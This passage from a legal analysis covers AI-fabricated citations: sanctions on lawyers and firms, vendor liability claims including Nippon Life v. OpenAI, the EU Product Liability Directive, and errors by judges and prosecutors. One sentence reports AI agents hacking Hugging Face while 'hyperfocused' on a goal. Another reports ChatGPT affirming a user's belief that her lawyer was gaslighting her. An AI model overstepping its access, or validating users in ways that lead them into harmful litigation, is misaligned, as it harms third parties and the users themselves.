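Courts also differ on how far to excuse junior lawyers. Robinson wrote that Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" by telling him to make limited edits to a brief by someone with 30 years of experience and not to review its substance. Cranford had also deferred to his superiors, but Manasco gave him the same penalty as the partners. Cranford was more senior than Doell and had filed the motions himself, which explains some of the difference. If courts excused every junior lawyer, nobody would be left to check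 what partners add. But correcting a partner can be risky for an associate, so it makes sense that Robinson ordered the head of Doell's firm to change how it worked.

### What a firm's AI policy is worth

Joe and Kula argued in their defence that their firm, Buether Joe & Counselors, banned AI in drafting court papers. Robinson gave this little weight. The ban didn't cover co-counsel from other firms, which is how the false citations got in, and the firm described no training, enforcement or checking to support it. She was equally unimpressed by Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again, because his main failure was not verifying its output. Seth seems to have come to agree. In a statement quoted in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), he said firms shouldn't research case law with AI unless they have strict policies on independent verification.

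A policy did protect the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger in a dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the firm's opponents reported invented quotations and statements of law in a brief signed by Richard Rollo. He filed a corrected version the next day, but it mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. He blamed a paralegal's check and complained that the other side should have talked to him before going to the judge. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, answered that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations.

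Delaware's version of Rule 11 also makes firms jointly responsible, so in July Will ordered the firm to describe its AI policies, explain how it had communicated them, and show any exceptional circumstances that should spare it. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that the firm and the lawyer apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions.

The request worked for the firm but not for Rollo. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help write the brief, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and didn't verify them before filing. Will fined him $2,500 but saw no point in ordering a course on AI ethics, because he had already taken several and led the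 firm's own training.

Richards Layton & Finger's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training. Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also records that the firm was not penalized.

A reasonable argument for this is that a firm gains less from spending money on prevention if it is liable whatever it does. But a written policy and a training course are cheap for a large firm, and soon most large firms will have both. If courts treat these as exceptional circumstances, joint responsibility will apply mainly to firms that were too small or too careless to adopt them.

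The people who broke the rules at these two firms held senior roles. Reeves was the assistant leader of his practice group, and Rollo was in charge of AI. Butler Snow's policy required permission from practice group leaders, but the firm's lawyer told Manasco that the leaders themselves didn't need permission. A policy that relies on senior lawyers to police junior ones does little about the senior lawyers' own mistakes. Courts could reasonably give a firm less credit for the policy alone and ask for evidence that someone had been checking citations before the violation.

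### Orders that reach into the firm

Some judges have tried to change how a firm works instead of asking whether it deserves punishment. After *Johnson*, Butler Snow promised to check the existence, accuracy and relevance of every citation before filing. Robinson required Joe and Seth each to file a certificate describing their firms' new procedures. In Maine, a federal judge ordered Kelly Guagenty to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports.

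The most intrusive order of this kind came from a county court in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in a divorce case, *Haddock*. Charlotin records that the court ordered an audit of the firm's knowledge base, in addition to a fine, a bar referral and costs, which it later set at $20,752. An audit makes sense if a firm reuses its old work, as Lunsford's team did, because a false citation saved in a template can end up in many briefs, including those by lawyers who never use AI.

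These orders are probably more useful than another small fine, although a certificate shows only that a firm has written procedures, and a court will rarely find out whether anybody follows them. About 90% of the firms in these cases are solo or small practices, where the orders are easiest to apply because the lawyer who made the mistake often runs the firm.

### Heads of chambers and managing partners in England

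In June 2025 the English High Court addressed the leaders of the whole legal profession in *Ayinde*, a judgment by Sharp that also decided *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £90 million, a solicitor had relied without checking on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist.

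Sharp referred the lawyers to their regulators, and also wanted the barristers' regulator to consider how others had supervised the junior barrister during her training. She said that guidance on AI was not enough by itself. Managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers, the offices that self-employed barristers share, had to take practical steps to make sure everyone understood their duties. In later hearings of this kind, the court would ask whether they had done so. Judges might therefore question the leaders of an English firm about prevention even if those leaders never signed a false filing.

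The public record shows little of what the regulators did next. By October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 British entries, some only suspected. Eighteen involved lawyers or law-firm teams, and only one concerned the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears serious cases against solicitors. Regulators can close a case without a tribunal hearing, so they may have done more than the tracker shows. Courts have continued to refer lawyers to regulators. In *Cork v Smith* in May 2026, the High Court publicly admonished a lawyer over three invented legal provisions and made a referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

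### Who ends up paying

American malpractice policies typically pay when a client proves that a lawyer's negligence caused a loss, but exclude fines, penalties and sanctions. Coverage is less clear for an order to pay the opponent's fees, because that money compensates someone, and it depends largely on how the policy defines damages. Policies also tend to exclude dishonest acts. That could hurt clients such as Affable, which lost *Flycatcher* by default, because the finding of bad faith that justified the default might also give the lawyer's insurer a reason to refuse a malpractice claim.

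The fine is a minor expense for a large firm. Butler Snow paid no fine, but it covered the cost of 28 outside reviewers and promised not to bill Alabama for any of the work that followed from the false citations. Butler Snow and Richards Layton both had AI policies, so an insurer pricing this risk would learn little by asking whether a firm has one. A more useful question is who looks up the cases a partner adds in late edits, such as those Reeves sent back at 2:45 on a Sunday morning.

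## Whether the maker of the tool can be made to pay

Lawyers, firms, clients and opponents have all paid for false citations, but the companies whose software generated them have so far paid little or nothing. That is easier to accept when a lawyer used a general chatbot for legal research than when the lawyer bought a legal research product that its maker advertised as reliable.

### *United States v. Farris*

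This happened in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky and was appealing a finding that he had led others, which raised his recommended sentence. His publicly funded lawyer, Steven Howe, had 40 years' experience. Someone on Howe's staff generated a first draft of the appeal brief by uploading trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Howe spent six hours adding to that draft, then repeated the process for the reply brief.

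The judges became suspicious because the electronic file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three invented quotations, one attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two to real decisions of their own court. Howe's brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded that he did.

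Howe admitted all of this promptly. The judges still denied him his fee, removed him from the case and referred him to the chief judge for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Thomson Reuters was not before the court, and every order concerned Howe. The judges also listed steps that lawyers who use AI may need to take:

- review and validate what the AI produces
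- consider telling clients about it or getting their informed consent
- protect confidential and privileged information
- adopt firm-wide policies on AI
- bill ethically for work done with AI
- keep up with local guidelines

All of these fall on the lawyer. The judges added that lawyers must know a tool's weaknesses "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Sanctions law gave courts little choice about whom to punish. Rule 11 covers lawyers, law firms and parties, Section 1927 covers people who conduct cases, and Appellate Rule 46 covers members of the court's bar. A vendor neither signs the brief nor appears in the case. Courts' inherent power to sanction extends further, and they have occasionally used it against outsiders. But it generally requires bad faith, and a vendor usually doesn't know that a particular brief exists.

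A sanctions hearing would also be a poor place to judge a vendor. Thomson Reuters had no chance to dispute that CoCounsel generated the quotations. Howe's admission and the file name are good evidence that it did, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* lists the case under the product's name, but Howe had worked in the same file for hours. Anyone who wants money from a vendor therefore has to bring a separate lawsuit.

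### How reliable the products were

A plaintiff in such a lawsuit would probably begin with the test behind the 17% to 33% range that Demir cites. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial products that search a database before they write. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose questions that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams; 70 depended on the place or date, such as points on which appeal courts disagree; 30 asked for simple facts about a case; and 22 rested on a false premise.

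The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, so an answer could fail even if every case in it was real. A separate scorer who checked 48 answers agreed with 85.4% of the labels.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
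| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did from memory. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's product generated a statement that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. It also described several decisions as holding the opposite of what they held, as Howe's brief did with *Washington*.

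These figures are weaker evidence against CoCounsel than they look. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and did not test CoCounsel's drafting. They tested the Lexis and Practical Law products in March and April 2024 and the Westlaw product in late May, more than a year before Howe's firm acquired CoCounsel in August 2025.

The newer tests by Liu and colleagues and by Demir suggest that invented cases have become rarer but misread ones remain common. Neither test covered the products that Magesh and colleagues examined. A plaintiff would therefore need the vendor's own test results for the version the lawyer used, which a lawsuit could force the vendor to hand over.

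### Marketing and terms of service

Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, advertised in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that searching Westlaw's database cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

These companies didn't all mean the same thing by "hallucination". LexisNexis seems to have promised only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool would meet that standard even if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. LexisNexis later clarified that "our promise is not perfection".

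Vendors promise much less in their contracts. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's position that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Contracts for business customers often move risk to the buyer. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* advises buyers to negotiate mutual liability caps and measurable performance guarantees. A large firm might get these terms, but a lawyer like Howe probably wouldn't.

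OpenAI relied on such terms when the radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements that ChatGPT had generated about him. The company argued that its terms and warnings told users the output was unverified, according to Akin Gump's *Open AI Moves to Dismiss Defamation Claim in Georgia Federal Court* (2023). A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of those warnings.

Contract terms can also make the marketing harder to check. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues had to enter their questions by hand, which is one reason they used only 202. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw product and granted access only after the first results came out.

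### Six claims against a vendor

The exact requirements vary by state, but in outline they are:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to prove |
|---|---|
| Breach of express warranty | The seller made a factual promise that was part of the bargain, the goods didn't match it, and the buyer suffered a loss |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The vendor carelessly supplied false information for use in business, and the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and lost money |
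| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the lack of it caused the harm |
| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the lack of it caused the harm |
| Consumer protection | A deceptive or unfair business practice caused the plaintiff a loss |
| Contribution | The lawyer and the vendor are liable to the same person for the same harm, and the lawyer has paid more than a fair share |

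The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs the sale of goods in nearly every state, stops a seller from making a specific promise, called an express warranty, and then cancelling it with a disclaimer. But an online subscription may count as a service rather than goods. Many contracts also state that they contain the whole agreement, which can keep earlier advertisements out of the case, and the code generally allows sellers to cap damages.

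The wording of the promise matters too. All the authorities in Howe's brief were real, so a tool sold on LexisNexis's narrow promise could have made the same mistakes without breaking it. Casetext's broader promise covers invented quotations, but Howe's firm would have to show that a 2023 advertisement was part of what it bought in 2025. The firm's best reply to a narrow reading would be that Thomson Reuters itself, in a December 2023 press release, defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

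**Negligent misrepresentation**, unlike the product claims below, exists to compensate for financial loss. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, on Canadian law, suggests it could cover a consumer who relies on a false statement from an AI tool. A Canadian tribunal had already applied the idea in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares.

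The passenger had no reason to doubt an airline about its own fares, but a lawyer has many reasons to doubt an AI-written brief, including *Mata* and the ABA's 2024 opinion. A court could easily find that relying on the brief was unreasonable. A lawyer would do better to claim reliance on the tool's advertised accuracy, because anyone can look up the cases in a brief but hardly anyone outside the company can measure the tool's error rate.

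Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even after taking all reasonable care. Lawfare traces the doctrine to the era of mass production, when manufacturers knew things about their goods that buyers could not discover. That reasoning fits closed legal AI products rather well.

A court would first have to accept that the tool is a product. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that courts have hesitated to do this for standalone software that informs or advises. Courts have been similarly reluctant in suits against social media platforms because they have not traditionally treated words and ideas as products (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

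Two older kinds of case suggest how courts might decide whether a legal research tool is a product, since it has something in common with the publications in both. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and were badly poisoned. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which judges had treated as products in other cases and which pilots use more like a compass than a book.

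Courts have recently become more willing to treat software as a product. In March 2026, a jury found against Meta in a suit over the design of its algorithm, a verdict that Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* calls a watershed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that, in a suit over the chatbot service Character.AI, a judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. An invented quotation is hard to classify under that ruling because it is an expression that results from a design choice.

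Even if the tool counts as a product, strict liability in most states covers injuries and property damage, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. A fine, a lost fee and an opponent's legal bill are all purely financial. This is probably the biggest obstacle for a sanctioned lawyer suing the maker.

The plaintiff must also identify a better design. This seems easy for quotations, since a company that owns a database of judgments could check each quotation against the source before displaying it. Misread holdings are harder to prevent. Magesh and colleagues attributed 61% of the Westlaw product's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning, and only 20% to poor searching. Ask Practical Law AI drew on a smaller library written by lawyers, but it still hallucinated on 17% of questions and did not fully answer most of the others.

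Vendors can answer a failure-to-warn claim by pointing to their terms, notices in the product and years of publicity. They can also argue that warning the lawyer is enough, since drug makers usually meet their duty by warning the doctor and not the patient. The plaintiff's best reply is that a general instruction to check the output is not the same as telling a lawyer that a third of the answers in a hard test contained an error. The plaintiff would still have to show that the more specific warning would have changed what happened. Howe told the court he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, so it isn't clear that he would have read one.

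Consumer protection statutes often make it easier to challenge misleading advertising. Magesh and colleagues caution vendors against overstating what their products can do. Some states protect only people who buy for personal or household use, which helps self-represented litigants but not law firms. Regulators can act even if no customer sues. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 over claims it had not tested.

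A sanctioned lawyer can't realistically recover a fine from the vendor through a contribution claim, because the vendor never owed the court anything and the fine punishes the lawyer's own conduct. An order to pay the opponent's fees is closer to ordinary damages, but the lawyer would have to show that the vendor was also liable to the opponent. The claim works best after a malpractice suit. If a client loses a good case because of a false brief and recovers from the lawyer, the lawyer can argue that the vendor helped cause the same loss.

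These rules leave a gap, because the claims that cover financial loss generally require a broken promise, reasonable reliance or deception, and product liability claims, which require none of these, usually don't cover it.

### Shared fault, or the lawyer's alone

A month after *Farris*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, proposed holding vendors strictly liable in cases like it. Under their "Architectural Defect Doctrine", a vendor would be liable for choosing a design that can fabricate sources if a feasible alternative fabricates none. They also proposed claims for breach of warranty and failure to warn, and argued that the drug makers' defence fails if the vendor's marketing led the lawyer to underestimate the risk. They predicted a verdict against a vendor on facts like those in *Farris* within five years.

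The vendor's liability depends largely on how the law treats the lawyer's failure to check the citations. A vendor would call that failure a superseding cause, a later act important enough to end the liability of anyone who contributed earlier. Austin Litle and colleagues treat it as comparative fault, which reduces what the vendor owes without cancelling it.

Suppose a brief with fabricated citations costs a client a claim worth $100,000, and a jury puts 80% of the fault on the lawyer and 20% on the vendor. The vendor's share is $20,000, but it would owe nothing if the lawyer's failure to check the citations were a superseding cause. If the lawyer sued the vendor over a lost fee of $10,000, some states would award $2,000. Many others, including Illinois, would award nothing, because they bar recovery by plaintiffs who are more than half at fault. Shared fault would therefore help clients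 much more than it would help lawyers who didn't check.

The opposing view is that the lawyer should bear the whole loss, because the lawyer was the last person who could have checked the citations and could have done so most easily. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes a version of this argument, saying that complaints about faulty motions should be directed at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file them. The lawyer has to read the cited decisions anyway, whereas a vendor can't tell which of its millions of answers will end up in a brief. Lawyers might also check less if they could pass part of the loss on to the vendor.

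These are good reasons to keep the lawyer liable, but they don't show that the lawyer can always check with the least effort. Thomson Reuters could build one tool that automatically compares quotations with their sources and run it for every customer, whereas each lawyer has to repeat the work by hand. This looks feasible, since Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent caught nearly all the altered quotations. Checking for misread holdings probably still takes the lawyer less effort, because the lawyer needs to understand the case anyway. A vendor could reasonably share liability for invented cases and quotations, while the lawyer carries most of the liability for misread holdings.

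Advertising also weakens the case for holding only the lawyer responsible, because a vendor that promises to save lawyers time is at least partly offering them the chance to check less. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers must either check every proposition by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, or neglect their duties.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The best-known attempt to make a vendor pay is a lawsuit against OpenAI by a ChatGPT user's legal opponent. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed it in federal court in Chicago in March 2026 over the legal help ChatGPT had given Graciela Dela Torre.

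Dela Torre had received disability benefits from Nippon, her employer's insurer. Nippon stopped paying in 2021, she sued, and they settled in January 2024. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that the settlement made this impossible. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied in February 2025.

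Dela Torre went on to file, by Nippon's count, 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the first case, and 44 motions and similar papers plus 14 requests for judicial notice in a second. She also demanded medical evidence from a Nippon lawyer who had asked for extra time after an accident.

Nippon identifies only one invented citation, *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly at 944 F. Supp. 2d 602. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, it generated the same reference. The name probably comes from a real Illinois Supreme Court decision about an arbitration clause, reported at 944 N.E.2d 327. The invented citation gives the wrong series of reports, as did two of the citations in *Varghese*.

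The lawsuit is therefore mostly about the volume and purpose of the filings. Nippon makes three claims:

- Tortious interference with a contract requires a valid contract, the defendant's knowledge of it, intentional and unjustified inducement to break it, a resulting breach, and damage.
- Abuse of process requires an ulterior purpose and an improper use of legal process. Nippon argues that OpenAI aided Dela Torre's abuse.
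- Unlicensed practice of law requires giving legal services in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The punitive figure looks unrealistic because the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times the actual damage are constitutional. That would suggest a ceiling of about $2.7 million here.

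The first two claims let Nippon seek purely financial losses without proving that the product was defective, but they require it to prove what OpenAI knew and intended. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ reported that OpenAI argued ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so. OpenAI also argued that software that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent these claims require.

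Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, objects that OpenAI wants to praise ChatGPT's legal help while denying that ChatGPT can give any. Nippon answered that it is suing OpenAI, which trained the model, is responsible for its tool under product liability law, and allegedly knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors users. Nippon also cited research finding that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persistence. OpenAI replied that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

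Nippon later filed OpenAI's report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. This contrasts awkwardly with OpenAI's court papers, but it is poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew about an insurance settlement in January 2025.

Nippon's own account also weakens its claim of inducement. On 3 January 2025, before the conversations that supposedly induced her to reopen the settlement, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to do so. ChatGPT may have made the breach much easier, but that isn't quite the same as inducing it.

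Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* considers the unlicensed practice claim the most novel of the three. It is also the closest thing to a court sanction against a vendor. Nippon cites *United States v. Johnson*, in which the federal appeals court for Illinois held that a court's power to discipline lawyers extends to non-lawyers who practise law. Nippon relied on a statute written for unlicensed individuals, though Kalish notes that a separate 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations from providing legal services and seems a more obvious fit. If Nippon wins on this claim, many people without lawyers could lose the only legal help they can afford.

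Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as essentially a product liability suit, and calls OpenAI's ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice a disclaimer with no safeguard to enforce it. Nippon dates that ban to October 2025, after most of the events, while Stanford Law School dates it to October 2024. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* identifies the defect as the lack of a built-in refusal when ChatGPT was contradicting a lawyer's advice. But lawyers are sometimes wrong, and a chatbot that never disagreed with them would be much less useful to their clients. A narrower safeguard, such as a warning that a signed settlement usually ends the case, would be easier to defend.

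The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one, including AI systems. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the directive also extends strict liability along the distribution chain. An injured person may be able to claim from an importer, or from a company that substantially modified the software, as well as from the original developer. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of service. Judges can order them to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

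All of this would help someone whom an AI tool had physically injured, but probably not Howe or Nippon. The directive compensates individuals, so a company can't claim for its own legal costs. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. A fine, a lost fee or a legal bill is a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, so a vendor could argue that a false quotation is bad information rather than defective software.

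If a person without a lawyer became ill from the stress of losing a case, the directive would cover that kind of harm, but it would be difficult to prove that an invented citation caused the illness. A law firm seeking its money back would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national law. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate directive, which would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

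## When judges, prosecutors or other public bodies rely on invented authority

Several judges and prosecutors have issued documents that cite invented cases. They signed those documents, whereas AI vendors escape court sanctions partly because they sign nothing. An invented case can do more damage in a ruling than in a brief, because a ruling takes effect whether or not anyone has checked it.

### Orders that lawyers draft for the judge

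The Volokh Conspiracy notes that judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders. This saves the court time, but it also makes it easier for a false citation in a brief to end up in a ruling.

Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce. She had moved to Texas, and her husband had notified her of the case only through a published notice, which an absent spouse may never see. The trial court refused in an order that cited two fictitious cases. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. Lynch did not address them in her response, which cited 15 cases, 11 of them invented or irrelevant. She used one of the invented cases to ask for legal fees.

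Appeal judges normally presume that a trial court followed the law, and Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Watkins held that the two nonexistent cases rebutted the presumption. The appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow. It did not determine "who (or what)" had inserted the cases.

Georgia's highest court faced the same problem in a murder case. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for chasing and shooting a driver involved in a hit-and-run. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed Payne's request for a new trial and drafted the order denying it. Law & Crime reports that Leslie's draft ran to 37 pages and the judge's final order to 33, so the draft changed before the judge issued it. The final order still contained at least nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the points they were cited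 for.

The chief justice raised the false citations with Leslie at a hearing in March 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026). Leslie said she didn't believe they had been in her version. Nine days later she admitted using AI for both her briefs and the draft order without checking the citations, and identified 12 more bad citations in her briefs.

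In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, Land (2026) barred Leslie from appearing in the state supreme court for six months and required 12 extra hours of training. The court also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented on that point because the district attorney had already apologised and disciplined Leslie. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) reports that the discipline included a suspension and a complaint to the state bar. The trial judge had to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers were allowed to draft, and Payne had to wait for it. Land encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully but did not sanction the judge who had signed the original one.

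### Whether the ruling survives

Two California appeals from 2026 had opposite results, mainly because of what the losing side's lawyer had done. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a man wanted shared custody of the family dog. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that his ex-wife's lawyer first cited the nonexistent cases. His own lawyer didn't notice they were fake and submitted a proposed order that also cited them. A court commissioner, now a judge, signed it.

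The appeal court agreed that the trial court had "erred by citing and relying in material part on fictional cases" (ABA Journal, *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*), but held that the man had forfeited his right to complain. It also fined a lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before signing, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

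In *H.C. v. Contreras*, a mother sought a protective order for her son against his father. The father's closing brief cited fictitious cases and misstated the law, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the court. The judge then refused the order in a ruling that repeated the errors (Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*). The appeal court reversed the ruling in May, finding "without doubt" that the judge had abused her discretion (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*). This is the hardest of these rulings to excuse because the mother's lawyer had already pointed out the errors.

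Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, argues that appeal courts should always reverse a decision that rests on fabricated authority, without asking whether the error changed the result. Appeal courts often uphold a correct result even when the trial judge gave the wrong reasons, but Mixon objects that nobody can properly review reasoning that depends on cases that don't exist.

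That is persuasive when the invented case was the main support for the ruling. If real cases establish the same rule, though, a new hearing would cost both sides money and probably end the same way. Automatic reversal would also have rewarded the man in *Torres Campos*, whose own lawyer had presented the fake cases to the commissioner. But forfeiture depends on the losing side noticing the error in time, which is a lot to expect of someone without a lawyer. Land's remedy in *Payne* seems a reasonable compromise, because making the judge write a new order replaces the false authority without necessarily repeating the whole hearing.

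### Errors from judges' own staff

In two federal rulings from the summer of 2025, the errors came from the judges' own staff. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a suit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers reported errors in it on 22 July, and Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later wrote to Neals about them. Grassley (2025) lists quotations the defendants denied making, quotations missing from the decisions cited, and cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his instructions and the school's policy.

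Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July that temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a law on diversity programmes. The order named parties who weren't in the case and cited sworn statements by people who appeared nowhere in the record. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the original order.

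Neals and Wingate both blamed the release of an early draft that had skipped their usual review, and both of their letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Lawyers have offered courts much the same excuse. In *Prososki*, Nebraska's highest court rejected that excuse after comparing the lawyer's two drafts. Nobody seems to have tested the judges' accounts in that way. The accounts may still be true, and both judges withdrew the rulings quickly once they knew about the errors. But Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, had to answer detailed questions from a court that could punish her, while the judges explained themselves by letter about three months later, after a senator had asked.

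Until then the two judges had disclosed little. Each had removed his faulty ruling from public view. In his final opinion, Neals said only that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Wingate had called his errors "clerical", and later explained that he meant failures to confirm information rather than mistakes in the core legal reasoning. In letters quoted in Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, Grassley held both judges to standards of candour at least as high as those for "the attorneys who appear before them".

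### The Crown Prosecution Service

In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has cited invented cases. It conducts most criminal prosecutions and also represents foreign authorities in extradition cases. One of its lawyers was opposing two appeals against extradition to Romania, in which the appellants argued that *Pilecki*, a 2008 decision on how to count sentences for several offences, no longer applied. On 3 June 2025 the CPS cited two invented cases, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, as later decisions that had followed *Pilecki*.

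*Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026) describes how a junior barrister for the CPS repeated the citations in a second document nine days later. Nobody noticed them when a judge gave permission to appeal. The junior barrister eventually found that the cases could not be located and told the CPS. The written argument of 2 February 2026 left them out but contained no statement to the court that the earlier documents were wrong. The appellants' lawyers raised the matter the next day.

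The CPS apologised and concluded that the citations had probably come from AI. Senior managers reviewed 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found no similar problem. But the CPS wrongly told the court that its barristers hadn't noticed the error before the other side did, and had to apologise again in June. Sweeting accepted the apology and described the episode in his judgment, noting that it had not affected the result. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* found no indication that he had applied the guidance from *Ayinde* on whether to take further action.

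In October 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to a boy's prosecution for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. The CPS's written reasons for continuing cited "*R v J*", supposedly a 2024 case, three times. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge. They asked whether the legal principles in the reasons were wrong, whatever their source, and decided they weren't. This is almost the reverse of Mixon's approach. The court didn't explain how the citation got into the reasons, so AI may not have been involved.

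*California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, Bac and Soholt, 2026) describes a California county prosecutor who cited three fabricated cases and blamed "scrivener's errors", or slips in copying. The matter reached the state's supreme court.

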